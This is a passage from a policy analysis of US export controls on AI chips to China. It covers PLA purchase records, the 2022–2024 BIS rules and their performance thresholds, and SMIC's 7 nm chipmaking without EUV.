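McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, searched similar records for the chips themselves. The amount of hardware varies enormously by task.

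| Military task | Chips it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a missile or controlling its engine | One or a few small chips, often made with older processes | FPGAs in the Javelin |
| Simulating hypersonic flight in detail | Thousands of processors with fast links | The supercomputer with Phytium's chips |
| Cracking passwords | A few GPU servers | A PLA cyber unit's request for four A100 servers, which Costello found |
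| Adapting an existing AI model | One or two GPU servers | A PLA laboratory's request for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which McFaul and Bresnick found |
| Training a leading AI model | Tens of thousands of AI chips | Chinese companies train them, and the PLA adopts the results |

### What the PLA bought in 2020

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (June 2022) was the first detailed study of the PLA's AI chip purchases. Its researchers started with about 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. Keyword searches reduced these to 323 contracts, 24 of which mentioned AI chips, according to Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. The researchers could identify 97 individual chips in them, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. They also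 searched for orders of high-end Chinese AI chips, including any from Huawei or Phytium, and found none.

Every contract went to a Chinese intermediary, and none of the seven suppliers was on a US list of restricted buyers. One of them, Sitonholy, was an official Nvidia distribution partner that also supplied universities. Another appeared to be a front company, because it shared its email addresses with dozens of other Beijing consultancies. The US Commerce Department did not sanction Sitonholy until 2024, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

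CSET concluded that controls on particular buyers, which Khan and Flynn's proposal depended on, were "likely insufficient" to limit the PLA's access to AI chips. But the study is weaker evidence against such controls than it first appears, because probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence. Washington did not control most GPUs, and its rule on military buyers did not cover chips that foreign fabs shipped from outside the United States.

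*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is stronger evidence that officials would struggle to identify the buyers even with better rules. The main reason is military–civil fusion, a Chinese policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities to modernise the armed forces. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. The study covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the biggest suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two thirds of those companies had started after 2010. The United States had sanctioned very few of them.

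To avoid this problem, the CSET researchers proposed controlling chips by their technical features, regardless of the buyer. They did not want a complete embargo on AI chips, because China bought about a quarter of the world's supply and American designers would lose billions of dollars a year.

### Purchases since the controls

Purchases after the October 2022 ban on the best AI chips are a better test of whether controls can keep chips from the PLA. Costello examined more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found a network of 374 companies, some of them shell companies. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China. In some cases, suppliers hid American chips inside servers they described as domestic.

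The controls did hinder the PLA. One of its main computing institutes had to relist failed tenders, and other buyers lowered their specifications. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reported Costello's estimate that the PLA took about a year to adapt. The records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but do not document any final delivery, so Costello overstated the evidence when he told the paper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

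Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches missiles and military aircraft, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two of Nvidia's H200 chips from a little-known Chinese company for 874,700 yuan, or about $65,000 each, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Washington had begun to license some H200 sales to China in January, but the university was still subject to a policy of denial in most circumstances. This case is a much better test of export controls than the 2020 purchases, because the chip needed a licence and the buyer was already on the list.

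The university also rents chips. In January its cybersecurity school signed two contracts for seven months' use of servers with eight H200s each. Each contract cost about as much as buying a single H200. In April another of its institutes bought time on at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, the same kind of calculation that Phytium's processors did.

The Jinan supercomputing centre, which BIS listed on the same day as Phytium, is also still buying Nvidia products. In June 2026 it awarded a contract worth about $22,000 for Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The cards may have been a weaker version that Nvidia made for China, but the centre needed a licence even for those.

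All of these purchases are small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The PLA's purchases of Chinese hardware may well be larger. Cheung and Lau describe one private company, 100 Trust, that builds computers mainly around Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips. Its military and defence contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan, more than C4ADS's total of about 12 million yuan, although the periods differ.

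The PLA is also adopting Chinese AI models. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and control groups of unmanned vehicles. One unit wanted a model for a cyber training system that could perform "intelligent attack". Some PLA researchers have doubts, and Cheung and Lau cite complaints that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and that researchers had tested the models on samples too small to trust.

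Public records have serious gaps, which could make the Chinese military's use of foreign chips look larger or smaller than it is. The PLA awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020 that CSET's researchers could not see, and its most important computers are probably among such purchases. Some of the public requests, however, may never have led to a chip or a working system. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reported that Northwestern Polytechnical's notices had disappeared from its website within weeks of the October purchase. Above all, nobody can tell from a purchase record how much the chips improved a missile or a cyber unit.

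### Whether the military needs many chips

Nvidia argues that the PLA does not depend on its products. Its spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA has asked for, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses "with millions to spare". A further argument, which goes beyond Nvidia's, is that the controls mostly hit civilian firms. Huawei alone makes far more AI chips than the PLA has publicly asked for, and Beijing can give the PLA priority. If the PLA still prefers Nvidia, it could turn to smugglers, who brought an estimated 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, according to The Wire China. That leaves companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek to go without.

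Ryan Fedasiuk, who led CSET's 2022 study, disagrees. He told Bloomberg that the PLA has no realistic choice but Nvidia, because nobody can match its quality and Huawei makes too few alternatives. But the requests are poor evidence of a shortage. A laboratory that wants eight GPUs and has years of code written for CUDA will probably ask for Nvidia chips even if Huawei has plenty in stock. For weapons simulation and small research projects, the objection seems largely right, since controls make the work slower and more expensive but don't stop it.

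The objection is weaker for AI because the PLA uses models that civilian companies train. McFaul and Bresnick point out that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, appear to build the country's best models, and that many of those models were trained on American chips. A chip that helps Alibaba train a better model can therefore help the PLA even if the PLA never buys it. Under this argument, what matters is how many chips China has in total, not the small number in military tenders.

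But chip controls can't keep every good model from the PLA. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s planned to use a model it called DeepSeek-70B. This was probably a model DeepSeek built on Llama, which the American company Meta trained and released for anyone to download. As long as developers anywhere release strong models openly, the PLA can get them however few chips China has, though it would still need chips to run them.

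Running AI across a whole military could take far more chips than any public tender has covered. If the PLA wanted models to examine every satellite image and intercepted message as it arrived, it would need more chips as the volume of data grew, and many more in a war. It would then probably have to take over civilian data centres, so China's total compute would limit what it could do. This forecast is reasonable, but public records so far mostly show prototypes.

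Civilian and military researchers already share computers. Northwestern Polytechnical rents its servers from Chinese computing companies, and Tianhe Xingyi's operators offer it for scientific computing and AI training in many industries. An exporter who checks the buyer of a server learns little about who will use it two years later. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow about 890,000 GPUs into China. It concludes that some of the benefit will reach prohibited military users because nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips.

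The Chinese military uses the civilian AI industry's models and rents its computers, which is a bigger problem for Khan and Flynn's plan than a few smuggled servers. Licensing can stop a company like Phytium from ordering its own processors at TSMC, at least once officials know whom it works for, but it cannot cut the military off from the civilian industry. Officials who consider military AI the main danger therefore have to limit what civilian companies can buy as well.

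## The October 2022 rule: the United States stops selling the best AI chips

In 2022 the Biden administration stopped trying to separate China's military buyers from its civilian ones. In late August it told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to ship their best AI chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia warned investors that the requirement put $400 million of quarterly sales at risk (Fortune, 2023).

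Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the reasoning on 16 September in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For advanced logic and memory chips, however, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Eighteen months earlier, NSCAI had aimed for a lead of at least two generations. A supplier with that goal can keep selling older chips and raise the limit as the frontier moves. Sullivan's goal sets no obvious limit on restrictions, because almost any sale that adds to China's compute shrinks the lead.

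### Chips, supercomputers, fabs and people

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens.

The best-known part of the rule covers AI chips. In the first version, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. First, its processing power, measured in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, had to be at least 4,800. A chip could reach that with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Second, it had to exchange data with other chips, apart from its memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more. By default, BIS denied licences for sales to nearly all Chinese buyers.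 It also extended the foreign direct product rule to these chips, so a Chinese designer could no longer order one from TSMC.

Under the rule, a seller who knows that goods will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, even for many chips that are too slow for the chip test. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 million billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large house. Roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s would reach that speed. BIS also applied a stricter foreign direct product rule to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including Phytium, the Jinan supercomputing centre and Northwestern Polytechnical University. One company objected that a Chinese operator could buy a smaller computer and quietly upgrade it past the limit. BIS answered that it would keep adding such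 operators to the Entity List, and that it expected sellers to act on what they learn in the normal course of business.

For Chinese fabs, the thresholds depend on the type of chip, as Wilson Sonsini sets out. They catch fabs that make:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat
- flash memory with 128 layers or more
- DRAM at 18 nm or below

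Anyone supplying production at such a fab needs a licence for every item the export regulations cover, including goods that other fabs can buy without one. Officials presume they will deny the licence if the fab is Chinese-owned, and decide case by case if its owner is American or from an allied country. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese toolmakers, as CSET had earlier advised.

The rule's most unusual part required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping these fabs make advanced chips, even if nothing they supplied was American. The Fujian Jinhua case had shown how quickly a fab can stop when its suppliers' engineers leave. BIS argued that military–civil fusion made it too hard for an engineer to know whether a chip would end up in a weapon. One commenter warned that some engineers would give up their American nationality and keep working.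 BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this and that anyone who did so should not assume they could come back.

### How the A800 and H800 passed the test

A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to avoid just one. The A100 scored 4,992 for processing power and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processing power the same and slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a second, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The resulting chip, the A800, was in production by the third quarter of 2022. Nvidia then did the same to the much faster H100 to make the H800. The H800's link was about half as fast as the H100's, according to a Chinese industry source cited by Reuters and reported in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

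Officials had a good reason to test link speed. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, while a chip in a games console works mostly alone, so the test restricted training chips but not console chips. But slower links delay training less than one might expect. Suppose a training run on A100s spends a tenth of its time exchanging data. On A800s the exchanges take 50% longer, so the whole run takes 5% longer. Developers can reduce the delay further by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data or keep calculating during exchanges. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* says the two chips perform almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

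### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS closed the gap in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it announced on 17 October 2023. Officials had learned that chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". They dropped the link-speed condition and judged chips by two numbers and by whether the maker designs or markets them for data centres. The first number is total processing performance (TPP):

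TPP = 2 × *M* × *L*

*M* is the maximum number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and *L* is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest TPP counts. TPP is close to the old measure of processing power, but BIS defined it more precisely after companies complained that there was no agreed definition of an "operation".

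The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ *A*

*A* is the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies. Only dies with modern, upright transistors count, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. The exporter's obligations for a data-centre chip bound for China depend on both numbers.

| TPP | Licence needed, denial presumed | Exporter must notify BIS first | No restriction under this test |
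|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density | – | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | Below 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | – | – | Any density |

An exporter who has to notify BIS waits 25 days and can then ship if officials raise no objection. Chips for gaming and other consumer uses are exempt from the controls if their TPP is below 4,800, and need only a notification if it is higher.

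The H100 does about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. Both are more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, does 74 trillion such operations on a die of the same size. Its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2.9, so it stays just inside both limits in the third row of the table.

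| Nvidia chip | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | TPP | Density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | About half the H100's | 15,800 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

BIS added density to stop customers from buying many small chips that together equal a banned one. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. Cutting the design into ten would bring each piece's TPP just under 1,600 and out of the controls. But each of the ten would need its own memory, packaging and links, so hardly anyone would want to train a large model that way.

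The limits also cap the processing power of a single die. At a TPP of 2,400, a chip escapes the limits only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. The largest die a fab can print is about 850 square millimetres, so a single-die chip has to stay below 2,400 to escape. Close to that figure, it still needs about 750 square millimetres. This is why the H20 needs nearly as much silicon as the H100 for about 15% of its processing power. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed, which largely determines how fast a chip can answer users.

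Nvidia confirmed in a regulatory filing, reproduced in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*, that the A800 and H800 now needed licences. So did the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. BIS also put two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' purchases abroad. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) summarised the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making a fast chip for China, because the rules would catch up. Nvidia still made another chip for China, the H20.

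### The additions of December 2024

Until December 2024, the chip rules let Chinese firms buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their own AI chips. On 2 December, BIS restricted memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Each memory stack in the H100 delivers about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, three times the limit. The rule covers separate stacks but not memory already packaged with a permitted processor, so it had little effect on Nvidia's H20. It greatly affected Huawei, which has to obtain stacks for every Ascend chip it makes. An exception lets American and allied firms send some slower stacks to China for packaging, with conditions on who buys them and where they go.

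On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, fabs and investment companies, and placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and related items. According to Squire Patton Boggs, these rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its efforts to build its own chip industry.

### What the rule kept and dropped from the 2020 plan

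The rule's controls on tools resemble Khan and Flynn's proposals. They use the foreign supply of chipmaking machines as the main chokepoint and let officials treat foreign-owned fabs in China more leniently, an option the two had suggested. But BIS set the cut-off at 16/14 nm, a much narrower limit than their 45 nm. It is close to the one Khan had rated in 2021 as highly effective in the medium or long term, and it let foreign toolmakers keep most of their Chinese market.

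BIS dropped the other half of the plan, the continued sale of advanced chips for peaceful commercial purposes. Khan had wanted to restrict chips only after tool controls had secured China's dependence, and then only for a few kinds of buyer, but the rule restricted chips and tools together and applied the chip restrictions to everyone in China. He had also wanted all the producing countries to act at once. Washington consulted its allies but moved alone, and the Dutch and Japanese governments added tool controls only in 2023.

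A chip ban takes effect with the next shipment, but tool controls work more slowly because a fab can run the machines it already has for years. Until the tool controls take hold, Chinese customers have a strong reason to buy domestic chips, and Chinese fabs can still make some. Khan and Flynn's plan would have avoided this period, but it would have let China accumulate compute in the meantime.

U.S. officials thought large-scale AI made it too dangerous to keep selling China the best chips. In 2020 the chips that seemed most dangerous went into supercomputers with known owners, so officials could block sales to those owners by name. Large AI models are harder to contain because the military can use a model that a civilian company has trained, so a country's total computing power matters more than who buys each chip. The 2022 rule dealt mainly with military and police uses of computing, but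 by 2023 BIS was explicitly warning that "frontier" models could help design weapons, pick out targets and carry out cyberattacks.

### The early case for the rule

Gregory Allen, who directed AI policy work at CSIS, a Washington think tank, made the fullest early defence of the rule in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. He bluntly described what the administration was doing as "strangling with an intent to kill".

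Allen thought that controls aimed only at the Chinese military had already failed. In 2015 the US government barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, but the university still built leading supercomputers with the banned chips, which it obtained through shell companies. Flynn cited the TaihuLight supercomputer, whose builders responded to the same restrictions by replacing the Xeons with a Chinese processor. A ban on a few named buyers can fail because they evade it or because they replace the product. Allen's answer to evasion was to stop selling to the whole country.

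Allen argued that the parts of the rule had to be judged together. After the August letters to Nvidia and AMD, critics had predicted that Chinese customers would turn to Chinese designers, who would then earn enough to catch up. Allen called their reasoning "sound" as far as it went, but a Chinese designer who won those customers would still need American design software and a fab. Foreign fabs could no longer make the designer's best chips, Chinese fabs could no longer buy advanced American machines, and Chinese toolmakers could no longer buy American parts. A later CSIS article, *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, argues that designers such as Biren and Cambricon had been perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the rule cut them off.

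Allen also expected the administration to hold the chip limits constant, so that the gap would widen every year without further action. BIS instead tightened them in 2023, but the gap did widen. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.4 years. They put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips at 23.6 times before Washington recently loosened the rules, and about 3.5 times afterward. These figures compare the peak speeds of single chips, so they overstate China's disadvantage in work that depends mainly on memory.

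### The early case against it

The critics' strongest argument was that the controls would push China to develop substitutes, and Allen's reply depends on how strong the controls on chipmaking tools are. In October 2022 only the United States had imposed those controls. Allen himself says China had been buying machines far faster than its fabs needed them, and nobody yet knew what it could do with the stockpile. A commenter told BIS that China would be under more pressure to find a way around the controls as foreign chips pulled further ahead. If so, the widening gap Allen describes would also give China more reason to develop substitutes. BIS replied to a similar warning, about Chinese suppliers of materials, that it had targeted "gateway items" China could not yet make and would adjust the controls if that changed. Companies also feared that China would invest in older chips and flood the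 world market with them. Officials acknowledged the possibility and said other agencies would have to deal with it.

American companies also objected to the lost revenue. They told BIS that earnings from China pay for research at home, and that foreign rivals would take whatever sales they gave up. BIS agreed that trade with China was valuable but replied that military–civil fusion had made it much harder to tell which sales were purely civilian. Allen pointed to the $52.7 billion that Congress had just committed to American chip research and manufacturing. By October 2023 Nvidia was worth about $1 trillion, so the worst fears had not come true in the first year. But Nvidia had been selling the A800 and H800 to China for much of that time, so the year is weak evidence of what a ban without loopholes would cost.

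Another complaint was that Washington had used up its leverage too early. By one estimate that Allen cited, Nvidia alone had 95% of AI chip sales in China, which made the threat of a cutoff powerful as long as sales continued. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether the United States had squandered future influence over China's AI and weapons programmes. Allen answered that the administration was giving up some of its leverage to keep the rest, because China would otherwise have caught up. That is a fair defence of the controls on chipmaking tools, which do protect the US lead, but a weaker one for the controls on chips. A chip ban holds back China's compute, but it also removes most of the threat that Khan and Flynn wanted to keep in reserve and gives Chinese chip designers the customers they had lacked.

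Critics also found the aims unclear. BIS cited China's human-rights abuses and its military to justify the rule, while Sullivan spoke of keeping the largest possible lead. A commenter quoted his speech to BIS as proof of a major shift in policy, and doubted that the United States could keep such a lead while alienating its allies. BIS confirmed that the speech had previewed the policy and said the controls were consistent with it, but did not say how large a lead would be enough. The aim affects almost every later decision. Selling an H20 to a Chinese internet company may do little harm if the aim is to hamper the PLA, but if the aim is the largest possible lead, both the sale and any limit that allows it are mistakes.

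## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, made without the most advanced machines

Allen's defence of the October 2022 rule assumed that Chinese fabs could not replace the foreign ones that Chinese designers had just lost access to. Less than eleven months later, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. How much this weakens his argument depends on whether SMIC can make such chips cheaply and in large numbers.

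### The state programme

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines that aimed for world leadership by 2030 in every stage of the chip industry, from design to equipment, and for Chinese production to meet 70% of the country's demand by 2025, according to Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, made chip self-sufficiency a priority, and in 2019 the State Council set a target of 80% by 2030. Chinese firms were far below these levels in 2018, when they earned $24 billion in a country that bought $155 billion of chips, or about 15%, according to Khan and Flynn. Their share of the chips that stayed in China was higher, because many of the chips the country bought went into products for export.

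President Xi Jinping presents the programme as defensive. In 2018 he warned that "key and core technologies are controlled by others", and in 2020 he said that foreign dependence on China would deter other countries from cutting off China's supplies. Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, replies that Beijing has also restricted trade to force policy changes on countries such as Australia, Norway and South Korea. But Xi was right that others controlled key chip technologies, and American sanctions soon strengthened his case for self-sufficiency. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that self-sufficiency became a top national security priority after Washington restricted the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. The memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full time for two years to remove American suppliers.

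Much of the money has come through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund* puts its three rounds at 98.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. Fortune (2024) wrote that the third round nearly equalled the first two combined, which would put the first at about 140 billion yuan rather than 98.7 billion. Local governments and state banks have added far more. Pottinger cites a 2017 estimate of $160 billion in earmarked subsidies and a 2022 report that Beijing was preparing about $150 billion more. The two sums together are six times what Congress voted for American chipmaking in 2022.

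Some of that money was wasted or stolen. In 2006 the Hanxin, presented as China's first home-grown computer chip, turned out to be a fake. In 2022 the Communist Party's discipline inspectors began investigating Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's former president, and Lu Jun, its former chief executive. The South China Morning Post wrote that the case might become as big a scandal as Hanxin. The third round started afresh with 19 state investors led by the Finance Ministry, according to Caixin Global (2024).

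SMIC's state support came mostly as cheap loans and equity, which Khan and Flynn considered less efficient than the research tax breaks that TSMC, Samsung and Intel receive. TSMC was also spending $34 billion on new fabs, nearly twice what China's national chip fund had paid out by 2018.

### Huawei loses TSMC and turns to SMIC

In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both. Huawei was also the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

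Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, at first because it had sold technology to Iran in breach of American sanctions. Huawei responded by designing replacements for American chips and ordering them from TSMC. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August it extended the rule again to any chip made with American technology and sold to Huawei. Huawei stockpiled chips between the two extensions.

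The cutoff still did serious damage to Huawei. The company's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021, CSIS reports. In early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. It sold its Honor phone business and its Intel-based server business to save its remaining chips for more important products.

SMIC could not simply take over from TSMC, partly because it had no EUV machines. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China, and in early 2020 it reached an informal agreement with Washington. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been ready to ship the machine and that SMIC had planned to develop its EUV process with European laboratories such as imec in Belgium.

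On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined the phone within a day. It concluded that SMIC had made the processor, the Kirin 9000s, with a 7 nm process called N+2. Sullivan said the United States would seek "more information", according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. Raimondo told Congress that the news had "upset" her but that she had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*.

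Washington's October 2022 rule was meant to prevent this by pushing China's logic fabs back behind 14 nm. There had been warnings, as SMIC was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest. It had been working on N+2 since early 2020, but officials could believe that it was still some way from making a phone processor. Mining chips are easier to make because they contain little of the dense memory that phone processors need.

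The licensing rules also had a gap. Washington put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but officials presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Few machines apart from EUV scanners meet that test. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment between 14 nm and the next node down. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, and between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. Some American firms avoided the rules by shipping machines they had built in Singapore or Malaysia. Khan and Flynn had also warned in 2020 that the existing controls covered every EUV machine but missed the more advanced immersion DUV machines, which can work down to 7 nm.

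### How a DUV machine prints 7 nm features

Engineers measure fine wiring by its pitch, the width of one line plus the gap next to it. The smallest half-pitch *R* that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is:

*R* = *k*₁ × *λ* ÷ NA

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k*₁ depends on how well the fab tunes its masks, illumination and photoresist. It cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure of dense lines.

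Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nm and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. At the limiting *k*₁ of 0.25, *R* is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, so the pitch is about 72 nm. A more practical *k*₁ of 0.28 gives a pitch of 80 nm. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm, and most have an NA of 0.33. Even with an easily achieved *k*₁ of 0.4, *R* is about 16 nm and the pitch about 33 nm.

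The finest wires in N+3, SMIC's latest process, have a pitch of 32.5 nm. An EUV machine could print them in one exposure. An immersion machine would need a *k*₁ of 0.11, which is impossible, so SMIC makes one coarse exposure and multiplies the lines afterwards:

1. The scanner prints sacrificial lines at a pitch of about 130 nm, well within its range.
2. The fab coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
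3. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, so the pitch halves to 65 nm.
4. It uses those walls as the new sacrificial lines and repeats the process, which halves the pitch again, to about 32.5 nm.

Stopping after step 3 is called double patterning, and going on to step 4 is called quadruple patterning. Both produce only regular stripes, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. Ahmad and Wagner inferred which method SMIC had used for the tightest layers from cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone chip from late 2025.

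| Layer of the Kirin 9030 | Final pitch | Pitch the scanner has to print | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 32 nm | 128 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | 130 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Second wiring layer | 38 nm | 76 nm | Double patterning |
| Third wiring layer | 40 nm | 80 nm | Double patterning |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80–82 nm | 80–82 nm | One exposure |

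TSMC had already mass-produced 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. It then adopted EUV because one exposure is faster and more reliable than a long series of etching and coating steps. Every extra mask has to line up with the pattern below it to within a few nanometres, and small errors in the film's thickness change the width of the wires. On the Kirin 9030, the wires in the lowest layer alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide.

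### Yield on small and large dies

Each added step can introduce more defects. The table applies the random-defect formula, e^(−*DA*), to a die the size of the Kirin 9000s and one the size of Nvidia's H100.

| Defects per square centimetre | Working phone dies (107 mm²) | Working AI dies (814 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 0.5% |

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 600 phone dies or 63 AI dies. At 0.65 defects per square centimetre, a fab would get 300 good phone chips from each wafer but only one good AI chip from every three wafers. This estimate is too pessimistic for real fabs, because defects often cluster and designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip. A common variant of the formula, (1 + *DA*/*α*)^(−*α*) with *α* = 3, allows for clustering. Under this variant, a process that yields 50% on the phone die yields about 4% on the AI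 die, which is still far too low to be profitable.

If each extra exposure, with its coating and etching, added 0.005 defects per square centimetre, thirty of them would add 0.15. The fab would then lose 15% of the phone chips and 70% of the AI chips that would otherwise have worked. SMIC could therefore sell a good phone chip while still struggling to make AI chips on the same process. One remedy is to make smaller dies and join them in the package, which TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

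Nobody outside the company has published a measured yield for SMIC. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, put its 7 nm yield in 2023 below 50% and reported estimates as low as 15%, compared with 80% for TSMC. For the next generation, which the press called 5 nm, a report copied on the forum SemiWiki gave an expected yield of about 30%. Wccftech covered a tipster's claim of 60–70%, which another tipster dismissed as invented. These numbers are rumours, and they rarely come with the die size, which is needed to interpret a yield.

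### N+3 and the 5 nm label

SMIC followed N+2 with N+3, a scaled-down version of its 7 nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified the Kirin 9030 as an N+3 chip and found the process much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

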